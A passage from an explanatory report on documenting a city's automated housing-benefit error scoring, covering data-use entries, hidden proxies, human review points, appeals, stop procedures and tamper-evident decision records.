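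The participants were deciding whether to adopt a system, not challenging a decision about themselves, and someone who has just lost a benefit might ask different questions. Still, the results suggest a page for tenants should begin with the purpose and the inputs, and leave most of the detail about training data to the version for auditors.

### The objection that inputs are not reasons

If the city sends the tenant a list of the 30 facts its model uses, she still won't know why it suspended her payments. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes a "data explanation", which covers what data the organisation used and lets people challenge data that is incorrect, irrelevant or missing, from a "rationale explanation", which covers the reasons for the decision. The page is part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO put under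 review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law.

Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that, under EU law, a public body's reasons for a decision should state which information it used in the individual case, how it processed that information and how the system's output influenced the decision. A general list of data types is not enough. The EU's courts already expect officials to base decisions on the most complete, accurate and reliable information possible, and a public body can prove that it did so only if it recorded the information.

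Galetta and Hofmann are less hopeful about describing the system as a whole. A French provision from 2016 gives people a right to information about the criteria used in an algorithmic decision and how they are weighted. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience with it unpromising, because the details of a system may tell people little about their own case. Like Rudin, they distrust post-hoc explanations.

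The reply "Our model had no rent figure for you, because it ignores figures over twelve months old" works well for the tenant because it describes the data and gives her something to contest. This kind of reply works less well for a neighbour who still scores 83 even though his data is accurate, relevant, recent and lawfully used. He can't learn from a description of the data whether the model weighed his circumstances sensibly.

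*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* also argues that people should learn about predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models disagree about the same person. This might give the neighbour another argument. Suppose the supplier trained ten such models and four scored him below 80. His suspension then depended partly on which model the supplier chose. If all ten agree, he instead needs an interpretable model or an official who will consider his case afresh. The paper suggests that where an organisation cannot support people in contesting its decisions, it may be questionable to automate them at all.

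### Proxies

A proxy is data that stands in for something else. Developers sometimes choose one deliberately, as when they use grades to represent a student's success. The second objection to data-use descriptions is that proxies can also be accidental, so an accurate entry for a harmless-looking item can conceal discrimination.

Suppose 20,000 of the city's 100,000 claims come from households in one ethnic minority. A few postcodes by the river account for 10,000 claims, 7,000 of them from that minority, and the model adds 6 points to every claim from those postcodes. It therefore adds points to 35% of the minority's claims (7,000 of 20,000) but to under 4% of everyone else's (3,000 of 80,000). The description "We use your postcode to estimate the risk of error" is true but doesn't disclose this difference.

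The city has to find the missing fact before it can add it to the entry. An analyst could give every claim the same postcode, rerun last year's scores and count how many suspensions disappear in each ethnic group. If the city doesn't hold data on ethnicity, it would need a survey or an outside estimate. The ICO expects designers to watch for hidden proxies in the trained model and consider whether the correlations the model relies on are justifiable.

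Several data items can together act as a proxy for a trait such as ethnicity. Household size, preferred language and place of work might jointly predict ethnicity better than the postcode does, even if each looks harmless in its own entry. Deleting the postcode may then change very little. An item-by-item description won't reveal such combinations, because finding them requires comparing outcomes between groups. The description should say whether anyone has made that comparison and what they found.

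### Descriptions that are true but too general

A description of how data is used should be specific enough for people to spot mistakes. A claimant could find no mistake in "We use information about you and your household to prevent fraud and error", because it would be true of almost any benefits office. *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in March 2026, gives a good example of a more specific explanation. A courier should be told that the platform expected a certain number of deliveries on a certain date and that the courier made fewer, rather than just "Your deliveries are slower than expected", which the courier can't check.

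A simple test is to ask someone who knows the facts whether they could spot an error in the entry. A claimant could do so with "monthly income: £1,900, from payroll data for June" but not with "financial information". More detail is not always better, though. A tenant who receives 400 technical field names is no better off than one who receives a vague description, and Partnership on AI warns that cumbersome documents can end up only protecting the system's builder from liability.

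A format with specific fields makes vague answers easier to spot, but someone still has to reject them. In the British school-places example, the fictional council filled in the field for human review with "sense checks".

### What to record for each data item

The city should describe each item of data separately rather than each dataset. According to research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, machine learning practitioners often build a dataset by merging features from several others, which makes it unclear whether to document the result or the sources. The city's claim record combines claim forms, payroll data and rent figures, which differ in source and age, so one entry couldn't describe the whole record accurately.

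Each entry needs eight fields. The table shows them filled in for a home address, which the city uses both to pay benefit and to calculate the error score.

| Field | Poor entry | Good entry: payment | Good entry: error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "Customer records" | The claim form, or a later change-of-address form | The same record, cut down to the postcode |
| Original purpose | "To deliver our services" | To set the local rent limit and send letters | Payment; the head of benefits approved this second use in March 2024 |
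| Stage of use | "Throughout the process" | Data collection and action | Preparation, model building and scoring |
| Effect on the outcome | "May inform decisions" | Sets the most rent the city will cover | Moves the score by up to 6 points; with an average postcode, about 300 of last year's 5,000 flagged claims would have scored below 80 |
| Age | "Kept up to date" | Staff update it within two working days of a reported move | The model uses a copy from the first of the month |
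| Known errors | "None" | Flats in converted houses sometimes share an address, so letters go astray | The postcode partly stands in for ethnicity; people who have just moved may be scored on their old one |
| Who can correct it | "Contact us" | The tenant, online or by phone | The tenant can correct the address, but an analyst then has to rerun the score |
| Ruled-out uses | "We never misuse your data" | The city does not pass it to debt collectors | The city does not use it to choose homes to visit, or to train other models without a new review |

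The poor entries could describe either use, so readers can't tell that there are two. If each use has its own column, a councillor can ask why the score needs a postcode at all. The city must know where somebody lives to pay housing benefit, but it could run the model without the postcode and see how many errors the model would miss.

Partnership on AI recommends recording a dataset's original purpose, because repurposing data can cause problems. It also recommends a new review if the purpose changes or expands. The date and name in the "original purpose" field show that somebody approved the change. If the field contains only "payment" but the data also feeds a model, perhaps nobody approved that use.

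Many organisations will correct a record on request but leave the decision as it was. A tenant who updates her address in May could remain suspended because of a score from April, so the "who can correct it" field has to state who reruns the score and whether she needs to request this.

"None" is rarely a believable entry under known errors. If nobody has looked for errors, the honest entry is "not checked". Partnership on AI suggests keeping a list of mistakes, stating who will update the data and how often, and setting a date after which users should treat the data as obsolete. It also accepts that nobody can foresee every harmful use, and for data with a high potential for misuse, it recommends listing the permitted uses and forbidding all others. That would suit medical letters better than the list of ruled-out uses in the table. Partnership on AI's *Data Curation* also includes a question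 about how long the organisation will keep the data.

### Inferred and purchased data

Organisations also create data about people. *Regulating AI at Work* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, 2026) defines algorithmic management to include creating information as well as collecting it, whether or not the information identifies anyone. A description that lists only what people typed into a form would leave out the scores, categories and guesses the organisation produced.

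The source of an inferred item is the method that produced it and the data that method used. Privacy International asks companies to describe how they calculate any complex input, such as a risk score, and which data goes into it, so that the score does not obscure the source and weight of that data. If the city fed its error score into a second model that decides whom to visit, a good entry would list the rent, income and household data behind the score and mention that the score rises when the rent figure is missing, rather than just give "risk level: high".

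An entry should also separate facts from the inferences drawn from them. Partnership on AI points out that data collected to classify facial expressions, such as smiling, might not be appropriate for classifying moods. Suppose the city buys data from a broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, and the file links a second name to a claimant's address. The city should record this as "second name at this address, according to a broker's file from June" rather than "second adult in the home", because the name may belong to the previous tenant.

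The ICO expects an organisation to explain how it vetted data from third parties. The city should ask the broker where and when it got each item in the file, and what the people concerned had agreed to. If the broker won't answer, the entry should read "original source unknown". The city would then find it hard to defend letting the item raise anyone's score without other evidence.

Purchased data must be corrected in both the city's records and the broker's. If the city deletes the second name but the broker does not, it may reappear in next month's file. The entry should therefore list a contact at the broker and explain how the city stops an old error from returning. Partnership on AI describes a similar difficulty with consent, which is hard to withdraw once other users have downloaded their own copies of the data.

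### Reuse for retraining

A caseworker reviews the tenant's claim to decide whether the city should pay her. If the supplier later uses the result to train a new version of the model, the review serves a second purpose and needs a second entry in the documentation.

That entry should state which result the supplier receives. Suppose a caseworker finds an error in March and an appeals officer decides in July that there was none. If the supplier copied the data in May, the new model will learn from the mistaken finding, even though the city has corrected its own records. The simplest remedy is to send the supplier only cases whose appeal period has ended, and to send corrections for any that change later.

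The entry should also state whose cases are missing from the training data. Caseworkers review only the 5,000 flagged claims, so the supplier would have no new results for the other 95,000. Any type of error the old model missed would still be absent from the data, and the new model would probably miss it too. A tenant who asks the city to delete her file should learn whether the supplier deletes its copy, and that doing so does not remove what a trained model has already learned from the file.

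### Privacy International's examples for platform workers

Privacy International's recommendations came from a campaign for gig platform workers, such as drivers and couriers, which began in January 2025 with the support of 12 other organisations (*TIME TO DELIVER ANSWERS*, 2025). Privacy International wants each platform to keep a public register of its algorithms and to send an explanation with every decision, and it illustrates both with invented cases.

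The register should record each input's source (the app, customers, the web, a data broker or an inference), its age, and how the company checks it. It should also confirm that the algorithm uses only data it strictly needs, and nothing collected outside working time. One example entry describes a system that flags workers whose contracts the company might terminate. The entry lists customers' reports and feedback as high importance, hours worked and jobs completed as medium, and location data as low.

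A courier would learn from this that they can lose their contract because of customers' opinions. But the entry omits how old a report can be, whether anybody checks it, and whether the app records location between shifts, although the group's own rules call for such details. Its dates also conflict. The system first went live in October 2023, yet the entry's figure for human review covers a period starting in 2021.

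The examples for individual decisions are stronger. In one, a driver takes a photo to log in and the platform refuses access. The platform should tell the driver which stored image it compared the photo with, how closely the two matched, how close a match it requires, and how the driver's earlier photos scored. Suppose the platform requires 90%, this photo scored 84%, and the driver usually scores about 97%. The driver can reasonably argue that the light was bad, without knowing how face recognition works.

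Privacy International also gives an example of poor practice. A fraud detection system rates a driver as medium risk after four failed trips and as high risk after three more. The driver gets a text message stating that he is above the local fraud threshold and what percentage of workers are in the same category. The message does not identify the failed trips, so he cannot reply that the passengers never turned up.

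Both register examples describe their systems as deterministic, which makes it fairly easy to rate an input's importance as high, medium or low. For an opaque model, the rating would depend on which attribution method the company chose. Privacy International accepts that some inputs may have no plain description. The company should then admit this, explain how it built and audits the tool, and perhaps publish pairs of similar cases with different results.

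### General-purpose models with unknown training data

The city can list everything it sends to the language model that summarises claimants' letters, but not the data the technology company trained the model on.

The AI Act gives the city some help by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a European Commission template. The requirement has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market before then. In the summary, providers report the approximate amount of each type of content, the main public datasets, and whether they used licensed, synthetic or user data. For content collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by volume, though smaller companies list fewer.

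From the summary, the city could learn whether the provider trains on its customers' data, but not whether the training data included a newspaper article about a particular claimant, because providers do not have to list individual works. The city also would not learn how any of the training data affects a summary of the tenant's letter. As Galetta and Hofmann argue, access to a general-purpose system cannot replace knowledge of how it processed the information in a specific case.

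The city's entry should therefore separate what the city knows from what it doesn't: "We send the model our instructions and the claimant's letter, with the name and address removed. Our contract forbids the company to train on either. The company's public summary describes its training data in general terms. We do not know what the model learned about particular places or groups of people." An auditor can test for the unknowns in the last sentence, for instance by changing the nationality mentioned in a letter and comparing the summaries.

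Galetta and Hofmann would require AI systems in public administration to identify the sources of their output, which some systems can already do. The source a model cites may not be the one that shaped its answer, but the city can check a summary directly against the letter by having the model attach the matching line to each statement. If the summary says the tenant has £2,000 in savings and no line of her letter mentions savings, the caseworker can strike out the statement without knowing where it came from.

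## Describing the points where people intervene or override

The tenant can learn from the city's list of data uses why the model had no rent figure for her, but not who could have kept her payments going. To find that out, she needs a description of the oversight points, the places in the pipeline where someone in a named role can check, change, stop or reverse what the system does. The city's caseworkers, appeals officer and operations manager all have some of these powers, but what happens when they do nothing depends on their role.

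### Gates and switches

People who take part in each decision are often called "in the loop", and people who supervise from outside "on the loop", but these labels are loose. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that writers use "in the loop" both for someone who labels training data and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They suggest asking instead whether there would be a decision if the person did nothing.

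They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, and they call this a gate. For example, a benefits system that drafts a suspension and waits for a caseworker's signature has a gate, even if she signs every draft. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them, which they call a switch. A benefits system has a switch if it suspends the claim on Friday unless the caseworker objects.

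When the caseworker is ill, the system with the gate suspends nobody, while the system with the switch suspends everyone. An older scale, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has, makes this difference look small because it places the two designs at levels 5 and 6.

Baum and Laux group human interventions by when they happen. People can step in before a decision takes effect, review past decisions and adjust the system for future ones, or set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. A supervisor who checks a week's suspension letters before the city posts them is intervening before the decisions take effect, even if the system made those decisions days earlier. The scheme has no obvious place for someone who reverses a single decision after it has taken effect. The housing-benefit case needs that role, so the table adds it as a fifth.

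| Human role | If the person does nothing | What the person can catch | What the person tends to miss | Example in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | No decision takes effect | Visible mistakes in every case that arrives | Cases that take another route | A caseworker decides whether payments resume |
| Switch before the decision takes effect | The system's decision takes effect | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Mistakes that look normal | None, because the software suspends claims overnight |
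| Periodic review | The system carries on unchanged | Patterns, such as a run of missing rent figures | Harm that people have already suffered | None |
| Limits set in advance | The old limits still apply | Kinds of decision that need a person | Situations that nobody foresaw | The manager sets the cut-off at 80 |
| Reversal afterwards | The decision stands | A wrong decision in one case | People who never ask | The appeals officer overturns a decision |

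One person can have different roles in different decisions. The caseworker has no part in the decision to suspend the tenant's payments and can only reverse it. She is a gate for the next decision, whether to resume payments. Nothing happens until somebody opens the tenant's file, so this gate keeps the tenant waiting, even though a gate sounds like the safest design.

The city could move the gate to before the suspension, so that payments continue until a caseworker has reviewed the case. Suppose reviews take two weeks on average and the city overpays all 1,200 households with a real error by £30 a week. The change would cost at most £72,000 a year, some of which the city could recover, and 3,800 correctly paid households would no longer go without benefit while they wait for a review.

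A gate also does little good if the person at it approves everything. Baum and Laux call someone an "overseer" only if that person is prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that a well-run switch can protect people better than a token gate, though they admit that nobody has settled how much risk reduction is enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

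### What to record for each oversight point

Two recent sets of questions are useful starting points for an entry. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into four steps: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Its template covers three layers of oversight. People handle single cases in the real-time layer, watch the system's overall results in the systemic layer, and enforce legal duties in the compliance layer.

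The team filled in the template for four uses, including a hiring system that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore gets a warning about sound quality and may ignore the score. Filling in the template also exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But the finished example lists "limited time" as a risk without giving a number of minutes, and it leaves the decision to intervene largely to each overseer's discretion. The test also has the weakness that Winecoff and Bogen found in most documentation proposals, because the people who designed the template completed it themselves.

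For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 488 questions. The questions on human oversight cover the stages at which someone oversees the system, whether that person can correct a misread CV as well as reject a score, and what happens to cases already processed when someone stops the system. None of them covers how long a reviewer has for each case, possibly because the questions are for providers.

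Neither set directly covers what happens to a case if nobody acts. An eight-field entry can combine the two sets and fill these gaps. The table shows the city's entry for its caseworkers.

| Field | What to record | The city's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sends a case to this person | A score above 80, which applies to about 5,000 of 100,000 claims a year |
| Role | The post, and who covers absences | Benefits caseworker; the team leader covers |
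| Information shown | What the person sees, and in what order | The score, then the claim form and payroll record, but not the inputs as the model received them |
| Permitted actions | Accept, change, send back or stop the system | Reduce or end the award, restore payment, or ask the data team to correct an input; caseworkers cannot stop the system |
| Authority | What the person can do alone | Restore payment; ending a claim needs the team leader's approval |
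| Time available | Minutes per case, and the longest wait | About nine minutes on average; no limit on the wait |
| Reasons required | Which actions need a written reason | Restoring payment needs one; leaving the claim suspended does not |
| If nobody acts | The default outcome | Payment stays suspended |

The last two fields show a problem that a flowchart would not. A caseworker has to write an explanation to disagree with the system, but not to agree with it or to leave the file unreviewed. The city could remove this bias by requiring a one-sentence reason for either decision and restoring payment automatically after, say, ten working days without a review.

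The information field should distinguish what is on file from what the reviewer sees. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that may treat an empty address field as suspicious even though the person has a protected address. The page is a consultation draft, and the authority published final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A caseworker can make allowances for a blank only if she knows that the model received one. In the tenant's case, she sees a rent figure on the claim form, so she has no reason to suspect that the model did not have it.

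"Change" can also mean correcting the data or changing only the outcome, so the entry should state which of these the reviewer can do. If the caseworker restores the tenant's payments but nobody corrects the rent figure, the software will probably flag the claim again the next time it scores it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes a manager who gets an alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to change anything in the system.

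The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends including the power to override in the reviewer's task description, but formal authority may mean little in practice. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recounts that a handbook in Polish job centres warned staff that the system recorded every change they made, and that staff rarely departed from its output for fear of punishment. The city should record who sees a caseworker's overrides and what they use them for, because she is much less likely to override the system if her manager counts overrides against her.

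### What "all adverse decisions are reviewed by a human" leaves out

The city could truthfully publish "all adverse decisions are reviewed by a human", because a caseworker eventually opens every one of the 5,000 claims the software suspends. A reader would probably conclude that a person catches most of the system's mistakes.

The reviews cover only 5% of claims, and no person reviews the 800 serious errors among the rest. Some of these errors leave households with too little money. A family underpaid by £20 a week loses £1,040 a year, which is plainly adverse, but the city's records show an ordinary payment. The sentence about adverse decisions is true only because the city counts suspensions, but not underpayments, as adverse.

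The sentence also omits the time. The team spends half a post on these reviews, or 770 hours a year:

770 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 5,000 reviews = 9.24 minutes per review

Whether nine minutes is enough depends on the decision, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority declines to name an ideal figure. Suppose a caseworker needs two minutes to open the file, three to read the claim form, two to compare it with payroll data and two to write up the result. That leaves no time to phone the tenant, who could have told her about the rent straight away.

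An average of nine minutes per review can mislead too. If 4,000 of the reviews are simple and take five minutes each, the other 1,000 can have 26 minutes, which is much better than giving every review nine. But an average can also hide rushed reviews. Twenty reviews a day take about three hours, so if 60 claims arrive in a day and reviewers get no extra time, each review shrinks to three minutes. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that reviewers do no other tasks while they review. With a maximum, a surge makes claimants wait longer instead of shortening every review, which is another reason to record what happens to a claim while it waits.

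The city could instead write: "Our software suspends about 5,000 of 100,000 claims a year before anyone checks them. A caseworker then spends about nine minutes on average reviewing each suspended claim and can restore payment. Nobody checks the other 95,000, and we do not know how many contain errors."

### Which cases a person sees

The city could send a caseworker every claim, the flagged claims plus a random sample of unflagged ones, or only the claims for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The table compares these options with the present arrangement. A full-time post is 1,540 hours a year.

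| Claims that a caseworker reviews | Number a year | Average time with half a post | Posts needed for nine minutes each | What nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 100,000 | 28 seconds | 10 | Nothing, in principle |
| Every flagged claim (present rule) | 5,000 | 9 minutes | 0.5 | All 800 missed errors |
| Flagged claims and 2,000 random others | 7,000 | 6.6 minutes | 0.7 | Most of the missed errors |
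| Scores from 75 to 85 only (suppose there are 2,000) | 2,000 | 23 minutes | 0.2 | Very high and very low scores |

Without more staff, caseworkers reviewing every file could only glance at each one for 28 seconds. Full review might work with ten posts, but the city would then have to ask what purpose the model served, since caseworkers would be opening every file anyway.

A random sample of 2,000 unflagged claims would include only about 17 with a serious error. Its main value is in helping the city estimate how many errors it misses each year, with a 95% range of roughly 470 to 1,300. A sample of 500 would be cheaper but would include only about four such claims, and the range would widen to about 200 to 1,900.

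The EDPS checklist suggests sampling decision logs, for example 10% of them, and including both positive and negative outcomes. For the city, that would mean sampling automatic payments as well as suspensions. Logs alone are not enough, because an auditor could learn from them that the software followed its rules but would have to open the claim form to find that the tenant had reported her rent.

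According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, mixing random cases with flagged ones also keeps reviewers from assuming that the algorithm had a reason to pick each case. This would not currently work in the city, because flagged claims arrive with payments already suspended and random ones would not, so caseworkers could easily tell them apart. The city would have to hide the payment status from caseworkers or have them review claims before payments are suspended.

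Sending only uncertain cases to a person seems to make the best use of reviewers' time, and the bank does something similar with scores between 600 and 640. This approach relies on the system to identify its own doubtful cases. The EDPS lists this among the common false assumptions about oversight, because a system that detects high uncertainty may still not hand over the case unless somebody has designed it to. A model can also be wrong with high confidence. The missing rent figure added 9 points to the tenant's score, so a household that would otherwise have scored 80 would score 89, fall outside the review band of 75 to 85, and lose its payments without a review.

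Facts about the data make better triggers than the score alone. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with the income a person declared, or when someone reports hardship without supporting documents. The city could also use a missing rent figure as a trigger, which would have sent the tenant's claim to a caseworker whatever her score.

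### One reviewer or two

If each reviewer failed to notice one wrongful suspension in five, a single reviewer would leave 760 of the 3,800 correctly paid households without their money. Two reviewers would leave 152 if their mistakes were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. Both would read the same screen, neither would see that the model's rent field was blank, and a reviewer who knows her colleague's answer may simply agree with it.

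The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. It also calls for a documented way to break ties and for records of how often reviewers disagree. The city's tie-break rule should cover what happens to the household's payments while a senior officer decides.

A second nine-minute review of all 5,000 claims would take another 770 hours. If caseworkers propose to reduce or end about 1,200 awards a year, a second review of only those would take 185 hours. The smaller review would cover the decisions where a mistake harms the household most, but only one person would check for wrongly restored payments.

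Two people with different expertise may achieve more together than two with the same expertise. The Dutch Data Protection Authority uses the term "team in the loop" for pairing someone who understands the decision with someone who understands the algorithm. A caseworker and an analyst reviewing the tenant's file together could have compared the claim form with the model's input and found the missing rent. Joint review would be too expensive for every claim, but feasible for those where a caseworker presses "send back".

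### Showing the score before or after the reviewer's own judgement

People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they get, which psychologists call anchoring. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence how the reviewer reads everything afterwards. It suggests having reviewers decide several cases before the algorithm contributes, then comparing the results to test whether there is enough room for human judgement.

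The city could build this into every review. The caseworker would read the file and record a provisional view, then see the score and keep or change her view, and the system would store both. This would take time, which she barely has. She might also miss a real error that the score would have prompted her to look for. A reasonable compromise is to show her the data the model received, including any blanks, at the start and the score at the end. She would then see the blank rent field, which is a useful clue, before the score of 83, which mainly shows what the model concluded.

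Hiding the score achieves little if the caseworker knows that every file in her queue scored above 80 and that the city has already stopped the payments. The benefit of showing the score late therefore depends on which cases she reviews, and it would be greater if the city also added randomly chosen claims to her queue.

Long experience with a system may have the same effect as seeing the score first. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could reach the same judgement independently from people whose judgement depends on how the system represents the case. They describe a clinician overseeing intensive care warnings who has absorbed the system's representation of a dangerous patient. That representation shapes the clinician's decisions even when they override the system. A caseworker who has spent years on claims the model selected might likewise stop looking for anything the model leaves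 out, such as underpayment. The EDPS checklist includes periodically testing operators without the system's help, and an entry could record when the city last did so.

### Appeals

An appeal differs from the city's other oversight points because the claimant has to start it. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish human intervention that is an essential part of a decision from intervention that a person can request after an automated one. They say people should be involved so that those affected can contest a decision and the organisation stays answerable for what its systems do. An appeal mainly serves the first purpose. It cannot replace the oversight needed for the second, because the city would then be relying on tenants to discover its mistakes.

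Most households affected by a wrong decision won't appeal. If caseworkers wrongly leave 760 households suspended and one in ten appeals, the appeals officer sees only 76 cases. The underpaid households among the 800 missed errors are even less likely to appeal, since they never get a letter saying that anything has happened. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are right. The Dutch Data Protection Authority advises organisations to count complaints and objections, which is worthwhile as long as nobody treats the count as an error rate.

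The eight fields also work for appeals, with some additions. The trigger field should include the deadline and how people learn of it. The role field should state whether the officer took part in the original decision. The default field matters even more than in a first review because an appeal can take months, so the entry should state whether the city pays the tenant in the meantime.

Above all, the officer needs to be able to check how the score was produced. If she receives only the caseworker's notes and the score of 83, she will probably confirm the suspension. If she can compare the claim form with the data the model received, and ask an analyst to rerun the score, she will find the twelve-month rule. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR gives people no individual right to learn about, or get access to, the person who took part in a decision. The tenant may therefore be unable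 to tell the officer what the caseworker looked at, so the officer has to find out from the file.

A successful appeal corrects only one claim. The rule that discarded the tenant's rent figure may also have raised the scores of hundreds of other households, but the appeals officer cannot change those scores. Gaube and colleagues would have her report the problem to the systemic layer, where somebody can change the system. The city should name that person, set a deadline for a reply, and require a search for other claims with the same fault.

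### The power to stop the system

Suppose a caseworker opens six files in one morning and finds that each tenant reported a rent figure the model never received. She can restore the six payments, but the software will suspend payments to more households overnight. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, a formal way for operators to pause the whole system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a general fault.

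In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, the manager who sees individual applicants can only ignore the score and report the problem, while the technician and the compliance officer can stop the module. This prevents one person from halting recruitment by mistake, but the person most likely to notice a fault then depends on others to act. A city that chooses this arrangement should at least set a time limit. For example, the operations manager could have two hours to decide after a caseworker's report, with suspensions pausing automatically if the manager misses the deadline.

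The entry also has to specify which functions the stop button switches off. The city's software suspends some claims and pays the other 95,000, so switching it all off would do far more harm than the fault. The safe state is to keep paying everyone and issue no new suspensions. A narrower stop would pause suspensions only for claims with no rent figure.

Stopping the software does nothing for people whose payments it has already suspended. Punzi and colleagues cover this in their questions about the stop procedure, and it is the question that matters most to the tenant. If the manager halts suspensions on 10 March, the tenant, who has had no payments since 3 March, will still get none unless the procedure also restores existing cases. The entry should state who restores them, how the city will select claims for checking in the meantime, and who may restart the system and on what evidence.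 The supplier's assurance that it has fixed the import tool should not be enough. An analyst could rerun the affected claims and check that the rent figures now arrive.

A good stop procedure can't make up for a bad design. The EDPS argues that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use. If the city's caseworkers made no mistakes, they would restore payments in 3,800 of 5,000 reviews, an override rate of 76%. The model may still be a sensible way to choose which files to open, because 24% of flagged claims contain a serious error, against 2% of claims overall, but a flag is a poor reason to stop a household's rent money before a caseworker has opened the file.

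## Keeping records while the system runs, including AI agents that choose their own steps

The city's entry for its caseworkers describes what they may do with any suspended claim, but the city needs a decision record to show what a caseworker did with the tenant's claim. A decision record stores one case's inputs, system version, output, human action and reasons. The entry also depends on such records, since the city had to time reviews to know that one takes about nine minutes.

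*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that compliance logs typically record only that a system made a decision. An entry might read "Claim 20417 suspended, 3 March", which would be almost useless to an appeals officer.

In other cases the information exists but is spread across several systems. The supplier's software may log the score, while the benefits system logs the suspension and the case-management system logs the caseworker's clicks. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered the model, the rules, the connected systems and human oversight together. Solozobov then proposes a format that covers all four, so the criteria favour it, but the gap in existing formats is real. If the city's three logs identify claims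 differently, someone has to match the records by hand before any review can start.

### A record of the tenant's case

| Field | Record for the tenant's claim |
|---|---|
| Case | Claim 20417, decision to suspend payment |
| Times | Scored 2 March, 23:10; suspended 3 March, 00:05; caseworker opened the file 24 March, 10:02 |
| Data | A stored copy of all 30 inputs as the model received them, including a blank for rent |
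| Versions | Import tool 4.2, model 7, caseworker screen 3, record format 2 |
| Output and rule | Score of 83; cut-off of 80, which the operations manager set in January |
| Meaning | Payment stops until a caseworker decides; this is not a finding that the claim is wrong |
| What the reviewer saw | The score, then the claim form and payroll record, but not the model's inputs |
| Action | Caseworker C14 left the claim suspended and asked the tenant for payslips |
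| Reason | None; the software asks for one only when a caseworker restores payment |
| Time spent | Nine minutes with the file open |

The cut-off belongs in the record because it can change while the model stays the same. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a system that stores the cut-off with every prediction, because reviewers must reconstruct the policy in force as well as the score. An officer who looked up a newer cut-off of 75 would think the tenant was eight points over, when she was three points over the cut-off used in her case.

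The "meaning" field comes from *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026). People read too much into status words, for instance taking "accepted" to mean "true". A colleague in the city's debt team could easily take "suspended" to mean "overpaid".

Brandes proposes that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, see what it may be relied on for, work it out again and challenge it. The tenant's record falls short on two of these, since nobody can explain why the caseworker left the claim suspended and the record doesn't show where to appeal. Official formats have similar gaps. Online platforms in the EU must use a standard form to report why they remove or restrict content. Brandes tested the form against ten questions that a record should answer. It covered four fully and two partly, and the four it didn't cover include how to challenge the decision.

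### Reconstructing the decision in July

The appeals officer compares the stored inputs with the claim form and sees that the model received a blank for rent. She finds the twelve-month rule in the settings of import tool 4.2. An analyst then runs model 7 on the stored inputs and gets 83, which confirms that the copy is complete. When he restores the rent figure, he gets 74, below the March cut-off. The officer knows that a setting caused the suspension, and she can ask for a list of every other claim that went through the same version of the tool with a blank for rent.

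If the record had no version numbers or stored inputs, and the supplier had since dropped the rule, the analyst could get only 74. The 83 would look like a one-off glitch, and nobody would search for the other households. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against a similar shortcut, where a record points to the "current" state of files that will have changed by the time anyone looks.

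If the record instead left out what the screen showed, the officer would find the blank but not know whether the caseworker had seen it. The screen never showed the model's inputs, so the city should change it, but the officer might reasonably conclude that the caseworker overlooked an obvious gap and recommend more training.

The missing reason is harder to recover. The officer could ask the caseworker, but after four months and perhaps 1,500 other files, the answer would be a guess. American courts also distrust such answers because, as Brandes explains, they judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not supply new ones. This rule is another argument for requiring a one-sentence reason for either decision.

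### False and altered records

The simplest protection against tampering is to let people add entries but not change or delete them. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) recommends enforcing this through database permissions and rejecting any human intervention that lacks a named reviewer, model version and rationale. A caseworker corrects a mistake by adding a new entry, and the original remains.

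A database administrator may still be able to get round the permissions. Software can make such changes detectable by giving each record a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code. If someone later fills in the blank rent field, that record's code will change and break the chain after it. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the city should send the latest code to its outside auditor every day. Solozobov notes that an early design of this kind protects entries made before an intruder gains control, but cannot stop the intruder from deleting records or adding false ones afterwards.

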